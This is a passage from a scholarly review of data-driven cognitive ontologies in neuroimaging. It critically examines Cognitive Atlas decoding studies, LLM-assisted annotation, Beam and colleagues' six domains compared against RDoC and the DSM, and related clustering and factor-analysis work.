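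This is less impressive than it first appears, because all maps from one contrast had the same labels and there were only 26 contrasts. A classifier could therefore get every process right by recognising the contrast, without learning anything about processes. Koyejo and Poldrack used ordinary cross-validation and don't mention keeping whole experiments out of the training data, which would be needed to rule this out.

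Varoquaux and colleagues assembled almost 7,000 brain maps from 837 people in 30 studies, covering 196 experimental conditions. They repeatedly trained a decoder on 27 of the studies and tested it on the other three. The decoder's first layer learned distinctions between related terms, such as faces and places, as well as broader distinctions. The second layer combined the results to decide whether each term applied. The decoder predicted most terms well in the held-out studies, and did better than standard classifiers and Neurosynth. Predicting terms for new people in a familiar study was still easier, so some of what the decoder learned was specific to particular experiments.

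However, almost none of the terms were mental processes in the Atlas's sense. Varoquaux and colleagues mainly used CogPO terms such as "faces", "left hand" and "auditory", and added only "language" from the Atlas, because too few of their studies had higher-level processes in common. Schwartz, Varoquaux and others had made the same choice in *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain* (2013), because terms for procedures can connect studies that don't clearly share any process.

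A missing term can also distort the results for the terms that are present. The map for "faces" included the amygdala, probably because faces arouse emotion and the vocabulary had no term for emotion. The map for "calculation" included a part of the cerebellum that other researchers had linked to working memory, which the vocabulary also lacked. The maps are therefore not a reliable list of what each region does, because some of the activity they assign to faces and calculation may come from other processes.

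Menuet and colleagues returned to the Atlas's own concepts, on a much larger scale. They downloaded maps from NeuroVault, a public repository, and automatically labelled each one with any Atlas concept that appeared in its description. They trained a small neural network on 26,000 maps with 96 concepts and tested it on 6,500 maps from a separate project. The test maps included 37 of the concepts, and the network beat chance on 35 of them.

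Menuet and colleagues then cleaned up the labels with general rules that merged synonyms, corrected common errors and added implied concepts. For example, a map labelled "auditory sentence comprehension" also counted as language. This gave them 39,000 training maps and 106 concepts, 51 of which they could test. The network beat chance on 92 per cent of those. For a map from an unseen study, it placed 66 per cent of the relevant concepts among its top ten guesses, against about 9 per cent for random guessing. On 23 concepts that Neurosynth also covers, the average area under the curve (the chance that a map with the label scores higher than a map without it) was 0.80, compared with 0.62 for Neurosynth. Menuet and colleagues had worked out many of the merging rules themselves from inconsistencies in NeuroVault, so the Atlas contributed more to the names of the concepts than to the structure.

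Working memory was one of the concepts that the first experiment failed to predict, even though it was a common label. Contributors to NeuroVault had used it for the standard comparison of 2-back with 0-back, but also for 0-back against rest and for tasks in which people only had to follow instructions. When a label is used this inconsistently, a failed prediction provides little evidence about whether working memory exists. Figdor made the same objection to the cognitive control study.

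Some of the successes are doubtful too. For "face perception", the network correctly relied on an area known to respond to faces, but it identified face recognition, a separate concept, mostly by the brain activity involved in pressing a button with the right hand. It confused emotion perception with face perception, because most experiments on emotion show people faces. Menuet and colleagues expect that the network would do badly on an experiment that used stories about happy or sad people instead. Testing it on whole studies left out of its training can't reveal this problem if the laboratories that ran them followed the same conventions. Menuet and colleagues recommend that researchers invent new ways to measure a process rather than repeat the classic ones.

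### Annotation with language models

Careful labels are scarce because people have to write them, and since 2025 researchers have been trying to automate some of this work. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o extracts descriptive information from imaging papers. Judged against carefully checked human answers, it was good enough to use at scale for the kinds of annotation they tried. This should help with facts that an article states outright. Deciding which process a contrast isolates is harder, and a model that learned to do so from the literature would presumably reproduce the literature's imprecise labeling.

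Peraza, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *NiCLIP*, use a language model to relate brain maps to Atlas terms. They trained their system on more than 23,000 articles, so that the numerical representation of an article's text would lie close to that of its brain map. Given a new map, the system finds the closest tasks in the Atlas. It then moves up to concepts and broader domains by what NiCLIP's *Functional Brain Decoding Tutorial* calls a noisy-OR rule. In its basic form, the rule is

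P(c) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − P(t))

where the product runs over all tasks t linked to concept c. A concept is probable if at least one of its tasks is. The system worked best with a curated version of the ontology. Under this rule, two concepts with links to exactly the same tasks always get the same probability, as they did in Poldrack's 2009 analysis, so the human-made links limit what any map can reveal about concepts.

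Another system, NeuroVLM, translates brain maps into free text rather than terms from a fixed list. Its developers trained it on 27,000 publications and their activation maps, and presented it at the March 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Using free text removes the Atlas's restrictions on vocabulary but brings back the ambiguity of ordinary scientific prose.

### Does the Atlas fix existing usage in place?

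A catalogue compiled from the literature will contain the literature's categories. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity and a Large-Scale Meta-Analysis* (2020) argues that existing cognitive ontologies in general have this problem, since most of their relations rest on what psychologists take to be common sense, and that they may miss relations that exist in the data. The decoding studies make this concern more serious, because every classifier trained on Atlas labels gives the existing terms another set of brain maps.

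Poldrack and colleagues had foreseen part of this and decided against an ontology agreed by a small group, which would have been useless to anyone who disagreed with the group. Each concept in the Atlas starts with one definition, which users can dispute on the concept's page. If they can't agree, curators can split the concept. "Working memory" could become three entries, for maintaining information, for manipulating it, and for remembering the parts of a task that change over time. Curators are supposed to decide such cases on evidence rather than popularity.

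Splitting an entry is a good answer to the objection that the Atlas imposes one school's definitions, but a weaker answer to the objection that psychologists may have divided the mind in the wrong places, because it only records meanings that people already use. Poldrack and colleagues looked to brain and behavioural data to address that second problem. Researchers could use correlations across tasks to test whether sorting things into categories and recognising things seen before depend on one process or two, just as they could to test the rival theories of how people stop a habitual response. The Atlas could not run such a test in 2011, and it stores no imaging data of its own.

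## How were six domains derived from 18,155 brain imaging articles?

The Cognitive Atlas starts with concepts and links them to experiments. In *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), Beam, Potts, Poldrack and a fourth researcher started with parts of the brain and grouped them by the words that appear in articles reporting activity there. They then gave each group a list of psychological terms and compared the result with two classifications that expert committees had written.

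### Coordinates and words

Most of the articles came from existing databases, with 3,346 from BrainMap and 12,676 from Neurosynth. An automatic extraction program supplied coordinates for another 2,133. The articles reported 605,292 coordinates, which Beam and colleagues assigned to 118 structures in an anatomical atlas. The atlas is probabilistic, so a coordinate near a boundary could count for several structures. Each structure counted only once per article, however many coordinates the article reported there. This left 625,714 article-structure pairs, so the average article counted as evidence of activity in about 34 structures, more than a quarter of the atlas.

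The team compiled 1,683 psychological terms from public sources, including BrainMap's taxonomy and the Cognitive Atlas. The list mixes constructs ("emotional memory"), processes ("retrieval"), stimuli ("face") and tasks ("face identification task"). The researchers left out the names of brain structures because these would obviously have matched the coordinates. They searched the full text of every article and found 4.8 million occurrences of the terms in 128 million words.

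Full texts include discussion sections, where researchers interpret their results. If an experiment unexpectedly activates the amygdala and the researchers suggest that the participants were afraid, the article links "fear" to the amygdala even though nobody measured fear. Some of the associations in the data are probably reverse inferences of this kind.

Beam and colleagues divided the articles at random before analysing them. They used 70 per cent (12,708 articles) to build the domains, 20 per cent (3,631) to make choices such as the number of terms per domain, and 10 per cent (1,816) for the final comparison of how well brain activity and terms predict each other.

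### Pointwise mutual information

Counting how often each term and structure occur in the same article would mostly show which terms and structures are common. Beam and colleagues therefore converted the counts to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a term t and a structure s,

PMI(t, s) = log [ P(t, s) / (P(t) × P(s)) ]

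where P(t, s) is the proportion of articles that contain the term and report activity in the structure. If the two are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0.

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 articles report activity in the left amygdala. By chance alone, about a tenth of the articles that use any given term would report it.

| Term | Articles with the term | Expected with amygdala | Observed with amygdala | PMI (base 2) |
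|---|---|---|---|---|
| face identification task | 20 | 2 | 10 | 2.32 |
| memory | 4,000 | 400 | 600 | 0.58 |
| calculation | 500 | 50 | 25 | −1.00 |

"Face identification task" gets four times the weight of "memory", based on ten articles. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes this as a general bias of PMI, which tends to give very rare words very high values. It adds that negative values are unreliable without an enormous amount of text, so many researchers replace them with zero.

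Beam and colleagues kept the negative values when they built their domains. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they assigned a PMI of 0 to any pair that never occurred together. So if the 20 articles on face identification included one with amygdala activity, the PMI would be −1, but if they included none, it would be 0, the same as for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts. This hardly matters for common terms, which occur at least once with nearly every structure, but it adds some noise for rare ones.

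### Grouping the structures and attaching terms

Each of the 118 structures now had a profile of 1,683 PMI values, one for each term. Beam and colleagues used k-means to group the structures into what they call circuits, for every k from 2 to 50. The values in these profiles correspond to words in articles, whereas those in the response profile of a voxel or a neuron correspond to tasks or inputs. Two structures end up in the same circuit if neuroscientists write about similar things when they report activity in them.

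Beam and colleagues then chose terms to describe each group. PMI was unsuitable because it favoured rare terms. None of the 25 terms with the highest PMI for the left amygdala appeared in more than 0.2 per cent of articles. They used correlation instead, which favours terms that are both common and specific. They calculated the share of a group's structures in which each article reported activity, then correlated that share with the presence of each term across articles. They kept the 25 terms with the highest correlations. For the group that includes the left amygdala, the top terms were "fear", "emotion" and "memory", which appeared in 10.8, 18.1 and 17.7 per cent of articles respectively.

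Next they shortened the lists. For each length from 5 to 25 terms, they trained logistic regression classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability. One set predicted activity in the group's structures from the terms (forward inference), and the other predicted the terms from the activity (reverse inference). For the final lists, they chose the length with the highest average area under the curve (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) on the validation articles.

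Each domain is a group of brain structures with its final list of terms. An automatic rule also named each domain after the term that co-occurred most strongly with the others on its list. This prevents researchers from choosing names that fit their expectations, but a single word can describe a mixed list badly.

### Six domains or eight

With k = 6, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Some are broader than their names suggest. Memory, based on the amygdala and other parts of the temporal lobe, also includes terms for arousal and for how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. Cognition combines cognitive control with emotion and salience (how strongly something stands out). Manipulation combines stimulus and response processing, which psychologists have long treated as separate stages, and covers frontal and parietal areas that other studies had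 linked to both attention and movement. Reward is narrower, covering the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, and structures in the middle of the frontal lobes.

None of the six domains is named after an emotion. *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presents this as one of the main surprises. Beam and colleagues consider it consistent with the theory of constructed emotion, according to which emotions have no dedicated brain circuits.

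With k = 8, however, the structures in the memory domain split into a memory domain based on the hippocampus and an emotion domain based on the amygdala. With k = 22, memory splits again, into domains for recall and encoding and for semantic and episodic memory (memory for facts and for events). Language changes much less as k increases.

Beam and colleagues ran k-means separately for each k, so the procedure did not force small domains to fit inside larger ones. Many did anyway, which is mild evidence that the groups are not just artifacts of the algorithm. But emotion has its own domain when the analyst chooses eight groups and not when the analyst chooses six, so the lack of one at k = 6 only weakly supports any theory of emotion.

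Beam and colleagues scored every number of domains from 2 to 50 on three tests, and the combined score had its highest peaks at 6, 8 and 22. They chose 6 partly for convenience, since it was the smallest of these and the easiest to interpret, and partly because predictions improved little with more domains. They say that there is no optimal set of domains, and that the usefulness of a grouping depends on what someone wants it for. All 49 groupings did better than chance on all three tests, so beating chance is not a reason to prefer one over another.

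### The rival frameworks

The more relevant of the two rivals is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) developed in 2009. RDoC was meant to give researchers an alternative to psychiatric diagnoses by describing mental illness as variation in basic systems of the brain and behaviour. According to NIMH, over 200 scientists contributed to the first version. RDoC's six domains are negative valence (responses to threat and loss), positive valence (motivation and reward), cognitive systems, social processes, arousal and regulation, and sensorimotor systems.

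The other rival was the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), the American handbook that defines mental disorders by their symptoms. Beam and colleagues used nine of its disorder groups, such as depressive, anxiety and psychotic disorders. The DSM isn't a theory of normal brain function, so it would be surprising if it organised the imaging literature well.

Neither framework comes with a list of search terms, so Beam and colleagues made one for each domain. They trained word embeddings, numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together, on 29,828 imaging articles for RDoC and 26,070 psychiatric imaging articles for the DSM. For each expert domain, they chose the terms from their own lexicon that were closest to its official vocabulary, again using 5 to 25 terms. For the DSM, they added terms for symptoms and disorders. They then assigned brain structures to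 each list by PMI, this time setting negative values to zero, and kept the structures whose association with the list was unlikely to be due to chance.

The data-driven domains divide mental functions differently from RDoC. Memory and cognition each overlap with several RDoC domains. Reward corresponds fairly well to positive valence but has more specific brain structures. RDoC's negative valence, positive valence and arousal domains were all strongly associated with the amygdala and the middle of the frontal lobes, and Beam and colleagues suggest that RDoC separates functions that the brain does not. They also suggest that negative valence is too broad, because it combines elements of their memory, reward and cognition domains.

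The first suggestion follows only if the data have fine enough resolution. Recordings from rodents show separate populations of neurons in the amygdala for positive and negative valence. An atlas that treats the left amygdala as one structure could not detect such a division. Beam and colleagues cite this finding but reply that positive and negative valence may still be more alike than different when only six domains are available.

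### Three tests

Beam and colleagues judged all three frameworks by reproducibility, modularity and generalizability.

Reproducibility is how well brain activity and terms predict each other in articles held out from training. For reverse inference, a classifier receives the brain structures reported as active in an article and predicts whether the article uses a domain's terms more than average. For forward inference, a classifier predicts activity in each structure from the domains' terms. The score is the area under the curve.

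The other two tests treat every article and every domain as a set of terms and structures. They measure the overlap between two sets with the Dice similarity,

D(A, B) = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For example, if a domain has 30 entries, an article has 90 and they share 24, the similarity is 48/120, or 0.4. (These numbers are invented too.) Each article goes to the domain it resembles most.

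Modularity is the average distance (1 − D) between articles in different domains, divided by the average distance between articles in the same domain. A value above 1 means that, on average, articles are more similar to others in their own domain than to articles in other domains. Generalizability is the average similarity between a domain and the articles assigned to it, which indicates how well the domain describes a typical article in that group.

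Both measures depend partly on the size of the domains. In the example, the similarity could not exceed 0.5 even if the article contained every entry in the domain, because the article is so much longer. Smaller domains also tend to have more uniform articles. Consistent with this, modularity rose with k, while generalizability fell slightly.

The table gives the advantage of the six data-driven domains over each rival, as a 99.9 per cent confidence interval for the difference.

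| Test | Advantage over RDoC | Advantage over the DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility, reverse inference | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.032 to 0.111 |
| Reproducibility, forward inference | 0.020 to 0.049 | 0.055 to 0.091 |
| Modularity | 0.031 to 0.044 | none reported |
| Generalizability | none reported | 0.051 to 0.179 |

The data-driven domains therefore beat each rival on two of the three tests. In reverse inference, the classifier ranked a pair of articles correctly about 2 to 7 percentage points more often with the data-driven domains than with RDoC, a real but not large improvement. Brain activity predicted every data-driven and RDoC domain better than chance, and every DSM group except psychotic disorders. The DSM's modularity was 0.029 to 0.045 higher than RDoC's, which surprised Beam and colleagues. They take it as a warning that experts who write categories with the brain in mind will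 not necessarily produce more distinct ones.

The reproducibility results come from the 1,816 test articles. The modularity and generalizability results in the table come from a larger "replication" set of 5,447 articles, which adds the validation articles used in choosing the terms and the value of k. Modularity and generalizability results were nearly the same in the articles used to build the domains, at 0.035 to 0.042 for modularity over RDoC and 0.055 to 0.176 for generalizability over the DSM.

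Beam and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling 1,000 times. With so few repetitions, the ends of a 99.9 per cent interval depend on the one or two most extreme results, so the limits are less precise than their three decimal places suggest.

### Controls

To test whether the words alone would have produced the same domains, Beam and colleagues repeated the analysis without brain coordinates. They grouped terms by how often they appeared together in articles, again with k = 6, and assigned brain structures only afterwards. The new domains included emotion and inference but not reward or manipulation. They were also more similar to the expert frameworks than the original domains were. For RDoC, Dice similarity was higher by 0.022 to 0.098 (99.9 per cent interval). The evidence was much weaker for the DSM, where the difference was 0.001 to 0.034 (95 per cent interval).

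This is the most informative control in the study. Domains built from neuroscientists' language alone resemble the categories that experts already use, and adding brain coordinates makes them less similar. This shows that the brain data change the domains, but not that they improve them. Beam and colleagues report how similar the word-based domains are to the expert frameworks, but not how the word-based domains score on the three tests. If those domains predicted brain activity just as well, the case for building domains from coordinates would be much weaker.

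Because the DSM has nine groups, while RDoC and the data-driven framework each have six domains, a second control repeated the comparisons with nine data-driven domains (k = 9). These kept their advantage in reverse inference, scoring 0.010 to 0.066 higher than RDoC and 0.029 to 0.102 higher than the DSM. In forward inference, they scored 0.027 to 0.052 and 0.061 to 0.095 higher, respectively. In the replication set, their modularity was 0.045 to 0.059 higher than RDoC's and 0.007 to 0.026 higher than the DSM's; the original six domains had not outscored the DSM on this measure. Their generalizability was 0.039 to 0.164 higher than the DSM's. The nine domains were also 0.009 to 0.024 more modular than the original six, as expected with smaller groups.

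The third control replaced logistic regression with eight-layer neural networks, which can learn more complicated relations between activity and terms. Beam and colleagues used them to choose new lists of terms and then repeat the comparison. Forward inference gave much the same result, with an advantage of 0.014 to 0.046 over RDoC and 0.049 to 0.086 over the DSM. In reverse inference, no difference between the frameworks remained at the 99.9 per cent level. The advantage over RDoC held at the 99 per cent level (0.007 to 0.050), and the advantage over the DSM held only at the 95 per cent level (0.0003 to 0.049).

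Beam and colleagues say the two kinds of classifier performed highly similarly overall, and the estimates still point in the same direction. But the advantage in reverse inference seems to depend somewhat on the classifier, which matters because a better set of categories would be most useful for reverse inference.

### Was the comparison fair?

The data-driven domains had an advantage in the comparison, even on separate test articles, because they were built to fit what the test measured. Beam and colleagues chose the RDoC and DSM terms for their closeness in meaning to the official vocabulary, but chose the structures, terms and length of each data-driven list to fit the relation between words and coordinates in the imaging literature. They then tested which lists best fit that relation in more articles from the same literature.

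Beam and colleagues say they split the data in advance to prevent a framework from succeeding by memorising quirks of particular articles. The split doesn't make the comparison equal, because if neuroscientists habitually mention fear when they report amygdala activity, they will do so in the test articles too. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), who later tested RDoC with different methods in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, acknowledge that data-driven models might be expected to outperform models defined in advance. A closer comparison would have started with the RDoC vocabulary and let the same classifiers choose which terms to keep. That would have separated the benefit of better categories from the benefit of tuning the lists.

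Beam and colleagues assigned brain structures to the expert frameworks, RDoC and the DSM, using all 18,155 articles, including those they later used for testing. This could have given those frameworks an advantage over the data-driven one in modularity and generalizability, but not in reproducibility, where the classifiers used all 118 structures for every framework.

RDoC also has a wider purpose than predicting coordinates. NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* lists genetic, behavioural and self-report measures alongside brain circuits, and describes the framework as subject to change as research accumulates. A domain that is hard to predict from fMRI may still be a good way to group behavioural or genetic findings.

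Beam's doctoral thesis, *A data-driven ontology of brain function* (2020), includes a test outside the imaging literature. She scored the notes from more than 20 million healthcare visits by how close their language was to each domain. The scores predicted later psychiatric prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths better than diagnoses that record a disorder only as present or absent, but only about as well as frameworks designed for psychiatry. That is respectable for domains that weren't designed for clinical use, but it also suggests that their advantage over expert categories may be limited to the kind of data that produced them.

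### Old words and uneven coverage

The method can group existing psychological terms in new ways but, like the classifiers trained on Atlas labels, it cannot identify a process that is missing from its list of terms. Some of those terms came from RDoC, the data-driven framework's main rival.

Beam and colleagues accept that researchers tend to look for functions that psychologists have already described, and to treat those functions as fixed things. They expect that both habits affected the words and coordinates in their data. But they argue that the same habits affect experts who write frameworks by hand, and that defining terms and brain structures jointly should reduce the problem. The control without coordinates supports the last point, since its domains were closer to the expert categories. They also argue that systematically analyzing thousands of articles avoids the bias of reviewers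 who choose what to read.

The data-driven approach can't avoid the bias in what neuroscientists choose to study. Quah and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the activation maps in their initial collection belonged to RDoC's cognitive domain and none to arousal and regulation. Their collection was much smaller and came from other databases, but experiments on sleep and wakefulness are presumably rare in the published literature too. PMI corrects for how common a word is, but it can't make up for experiments that nobody has run. A function that few people study has little chance of forming its own domain when k is only 6.

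Another problem is that Beam and colleagues assigned terms and coordinates to whole articles. If an article reports one experiment on faces and another on arithmetic, the brain structures from both experiments are linked to both sets of terms. They call this "blurring", and expect that with enough articles the consistent associations will still stand out. That seems reasonable for functions that researchers study separately in most articles, but less convincing for functions usually studied together, because the blurred associations are then consistent too. They add that a larger k can provide finer domains, but that wouldn't show which experiment in an article activated which structures.

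K-means also puts every structure in exactly one domain. This is a poor fit for the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are active in so many tasks that they may coordinate other networks. Beam and colleagues recognise that their framework assumes each mental function has its own set of structures, with no overlap, and that each structure serves a set of related functions. They say a future framework will need to allow for different kinds of relation between structure and function.

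They describe the domains as a first step and call for checks with other kinds of recording. They also want later versions to specify how categories relate to and depend on one another. The current links between the solutions for 6, 8 and 22 domains show only how much their terms and structures overlap. A link from memory in the six-domain solution to emotion in the eight-domain solution doesn't mean that emotion is a kind of memory, or a part of it.

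## Do other data and methods give the same mental categories?

Beam and colleagues derived their six domains from one collection of articles using one clustering method. If those domains reflect how the brain organises mental functions, other data and methods should produce similar domains. Since 2009, researchers have run comparable analyses on published coordinates, new scans and behaviour alone. Comparing the results requires care because some researchers grouped brain locations while others grouped tasks, words or test scores.

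### Networks and topics in published articles

Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, used 7,342 sets of peak coordinates in BrainMap, from nearly 30,000 participants. They turned each set into a rough brain image by placing a blob of fixed size at every peak, then used independent component analysis to split the images into 20 spatial patterns. They separately ran the same analysis on scans of 36 people at rest.

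Ten patterns clearly matched between the two analyses, with an average spatial correlation of 0.53. Three covered visual areas. The others were a sensorimotor network, an auditory network, the cerebellum, an "executive control" network in the middle of the frontal lobes, two mirror-image networks in frontal and parietal cortex, and the default mode network, which tends to become less active when people start a task. The patterns were interpreted using BrainMap's 66 behavioural categories. The sensory and motor networks were associated with the expected categories, and one of the mirror-image networks was associated with language. The executive network was associated with several kinds of cognition, but also with inhibition, emotion and pain. None of the ten was specific to memory or emotion.

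The resting scans make this stronger evidence than another analysis of BrainMap would have been, because people at rest aren't doing a psychologist's task. The networks therefore can't simply reflect which experiments psychologists like to run. But the match only shows that regions whose activity fluctuates together at rest also tend to be active together in experiments. It doesn't validate the mental labels, which came from BrainMap's coders.

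In *Discovering relations between mind, brain, and mental disorders using topic mapping* (2012), Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues started from words instead. They used a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. On the full text of 5,809 articles, the model found many topics about methods, so they kept only terms for the 605 mental concepts in the Cognitive Atlas. A model with 130 topics best predicted held-out articles. The most widespread topics concerned movement, emotion, hearing, attention and working memory.

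After grouping the words into topics, they tested which voxels were reported as active in articles on each topic. The emotion topic was associated with the amygdala and the working memory topic with frontal and parietal cortex, much as earlier studies would suggest. This supports the brain maps more than the categories, because brain activity did not influence which words were grouped together.

They also built a topic model from 55 terms for mental disorders. The same statistical test favoured 60 topics, but several of these were identical, so they used 29. An automatic rule for choosing the number of groups can therefore give more groups than the data support.

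### Two sets of probabilities

In 2015 Yeo and colleagues applied a similar model to brain activity, with tasks in place of articles and voxels in place of words. According to MIT CSAIL's *Interacting with an estimated cognitive ontology* (2015), an interactive companion to their paper, the model assumes that a task engages several cognitive components, each of which several brain regions support. For a task t and a voxel v, this gives

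Pr(v | t) = Σ꜀ Pr(c | t) × Pr(v | c)

where the sum runs over all components c. The first set of probabilities, Pr(c | t), describes how much each component contributes to a task. The second, Pr(v | c), describes where in the brain each component produces activity.

Here is an invented example with two components and only three brain locations:

| | Visual | Motor | Frontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
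| Component B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Task 1 (30% A, 70% B) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 (80% A, 20% B) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The algorithm receives only data like the last two rows, without the percentages, and has to recover everything else. A common way to fit such a model is to start with guesses and alternate between two steps. The algorithm first estimates how likely each component is to have produced each reported activation. If the guesses were the numbers in the table, a frontal activation in task 1 would have come from component B with probability (0.70 × 0.70) / 0.55, or 0.89. The algorithm then uses these estimates to update both sets of probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the probabilities barely change.

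For each component, the values of Pr(v | c) add up to 1 across the brain's voxels, so they describe how the component's activity is distributed. They don't give the probability that a voxel is active when the component is engaged, which forward inference requires. For each task, the values of Pr(c | t) add up to 1 across components, so an easy and a hard version of a task can have the same mixture of components even if the hard one produces far more activity.

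Yeo and colleagues applied the model to 83 BrainMap tasks and estimated 12 components. Most activate both hemispheres, but one is largely confined to the left. Some of the 12 merge in the 11-component model, and one splits in the 13-component model, so neighbouring solutions look like coarser and finer versions of one another. The tasks were BrainMap's categories, and the model gives every experiment in a category the same mixture of components. The analysis can therefore show that two tasks share components, but not that a category combines two different tasks.

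### How much do existing labels explain?

In 2020 another research group measured how well existing labels explained the variation among activation maps. The type of task explained more than the supposed cognitive process did. To the researchers' surprise, which study a map came from explained close to half of the variation. They then used a clustering method that allows groups to overlap and found four underlying patterns, each a recurring configuration of well-known brain networks. These four patterns explained more variation than all the conventional labels combined.

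The comparison gives the four patterns an advantage, because the researchers derived them from the same maps they were trying to explain. But study identity has as many values as there are studies, so it can fit a lot of variation by chance. Even so, the result shows a risk in clustering published data. Maps from the same study often share participants, a scanner and a set of pictures, and an algorithm may group them for any of those reasons.

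### Many tasks in the same people

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving the same people many different tasks. King and colleagues did this in 2019 to map the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. They used 47 conditions, according to *Mental Visualization in the Cerebellum*. *Population-wide cerebellar growth models of children and adolescents* lists their ten regions: left-hand presses, right-hand presses, rapid eye movements, watching actions, divided attention (one region on each side), narrative, word comprehension, verbal fluency and autobiographical recall. The regions predicted functional boundaries in a new set of tasks better than existing maps based on anatomy or on scans of people at rest.

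Later maps of the cerebellum only partly agree with this one. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* describes a group of four regions for executive control, much of which surrounds a single domain for social, linguistic and spatial tasks. *A Functional Atlas of the Cerebellum Based on NeuroSynth Task Coordinates* reports good agreement with earlier maps for executive control, language and thinking about other people's minds, but not for the visual network. Vision is among the most reliable groups in studies of the whole brain, so the categories may depend on the part of the brain being mapped.

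In *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain*, Nakai and Nishimoto (2020) scanned six people doing 103 tasks, from pressing a button to judging poems and imagining the future. They grouped the tasks rather than the brain regions, using hierarchical clustering to join the tasks with the most similar activity, then the most similar groups, until everything formed one tree. They cut the tree into six clusters by eye and called them visual, auditory, motor, language, memory and introspection.

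Some of these names are misleading. The memory cluster includes arithmetic, and the Neurosynth terms whose maps best match it include "working memory", "calculation" and "executive". Recalling one's past is in the introspection cluster, along with imagining the future. There is no emotion cluster, so judging the emotion in a voice is grouped with a rhythm task in the auditory cluster, and rating disgusting or painful pictures is in the visual cluster. The sense people used seems to have mattered at least as much as what they had to do.

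For their main validation, Nakai and Nishimoto trained a model on 80 per cent of the tasks and predicted brain activity for the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.32, and it was still 0.29 after they removed visual, auditory and motor effects. The model described each task by its similarity to 715 Neurosynth maps and didn't use the six clusters. The result therefore shows that brain activity varies systematically across tasks, but this is compatible with many other ways of dividing the tasks into clusters.

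### Categories from behaviour

Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, tried to build an ontology without brain data. They studied self-regulation, roughly the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of one's goals. Psychologists measure it with both laboratory tasks and questionnaires, so people's scores on the two should correlate, but they barely did.

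*Uncovering mental and neural structure through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2018), an earlier summary, describes a study of 522 people recruited online. The researchers gave them 63 tasks and questionnaires and computed 206 scores for each person. Task and questionnaire scores correlated so weakly, even when they supposedly measured the same construct, that the researchers had to analyse them separately.

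The tasks reduced to five dimensions. Three were speed of processing, caution, and the time taken by perception and movement, which all come from a model in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to decide. The other two were discounting of delayed rewards and strategic information processing. The battery was meant to cover working memory and cognitive control, among other constructs, but neither is one of the five dimensions. The questionnaires predicted real-life outcomes such as binge drinking moderately well, while the tasks had almost no predictive value.

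These dimensions describe how people differ, not how the mind works. If everyone held words in mind equally well, that ability would not appear in a factor analysis of their scores, even if the tasks depended on it. The absence of a control dimension is therefore weak evidence against cognitive control as a process, but much better evidence that the scores psychologists call "control" don't measure one shared trait. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a 2026 study of German primary-school children, notes that factor models in this area have often given inconsistent results.

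The researchers also planned to compare the behavioural dimensions with brain activity in 100 people who did ten of the tasks in a scanner. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* (Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset, which should allow a direct test of whether tasks grouped together by behaviour are also grouped together by brain activity.

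### The Research Domain Criteria and whole-brain maps

Beam and colleagues compared their domains with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) using coordinates and words. Quah and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with full activation maps. They collected 84 maps from 19 studies, with 6,192 participants, and assigned each map to an RDoC domain based on its task description. Because cognitive tasks dominated the collection, they built their models on a more balanced set of 37 maps and kept the other 47 for testing. The set of 37 still included 15 cognitive maps and only four sensorimotor ones.

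They used maps that compare a task with a baseline, to keep the activity that different tasks share. They left out maps from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study, because these were more similar to one another than to other maps. The similarity probably arose because the maps came from the same people. They converted each remaining map into a list of activity levels in 347 brain regions.

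A factor model explains the similarities between maps by a few underlying brain patterns. Quah and colleagues compared models that had only specific factors, each shared by some of the maps, with bifactor models, which add one general factor for all maps. In its simplest form, a bifactor model represents activity in region r on map m as

y(r, m) = a(m) × G(r) + b(m) × F(r) + error

where G is the general pattern, F is the specific pattern for that map's group, and a and b are loadings, which describe how strongly the map expresses each pattern. They built both kinds of model twice, once with the five RDoC domains for which they had maps and once with eight factors derived from the data. They chose eight because that was the largest number of factors that explained more variation than random data would.

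The data-driven bifactor model fitted the 37 maps best, and adding a general factor also improved the RDoC model. But on measures that penalise extra parameters, the data-driven model did better without a general factor than with one. Quah and colleagues report tiny p-values for the differences, but they calculated these by treating thousands of resamplings of the same maps as separate observations. The p-values are therefore weak evidence that another 37 maps would give the same ranking.

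The sensorimotor domain corresponded closely to one data-driven factor, and the positive valence and social domains each had one strong counterpart. The cognitive domain spread across several factors, and Quah and colleagues suggest dividing it. Attention, working memory, semantic processing or perception, and theory of mind (reasoning about what others think) each formed a separate factor. Results were less clear for negative valence, whose maps loaded on several factors, though the domain's overall brain pattern correlated strongly with two.

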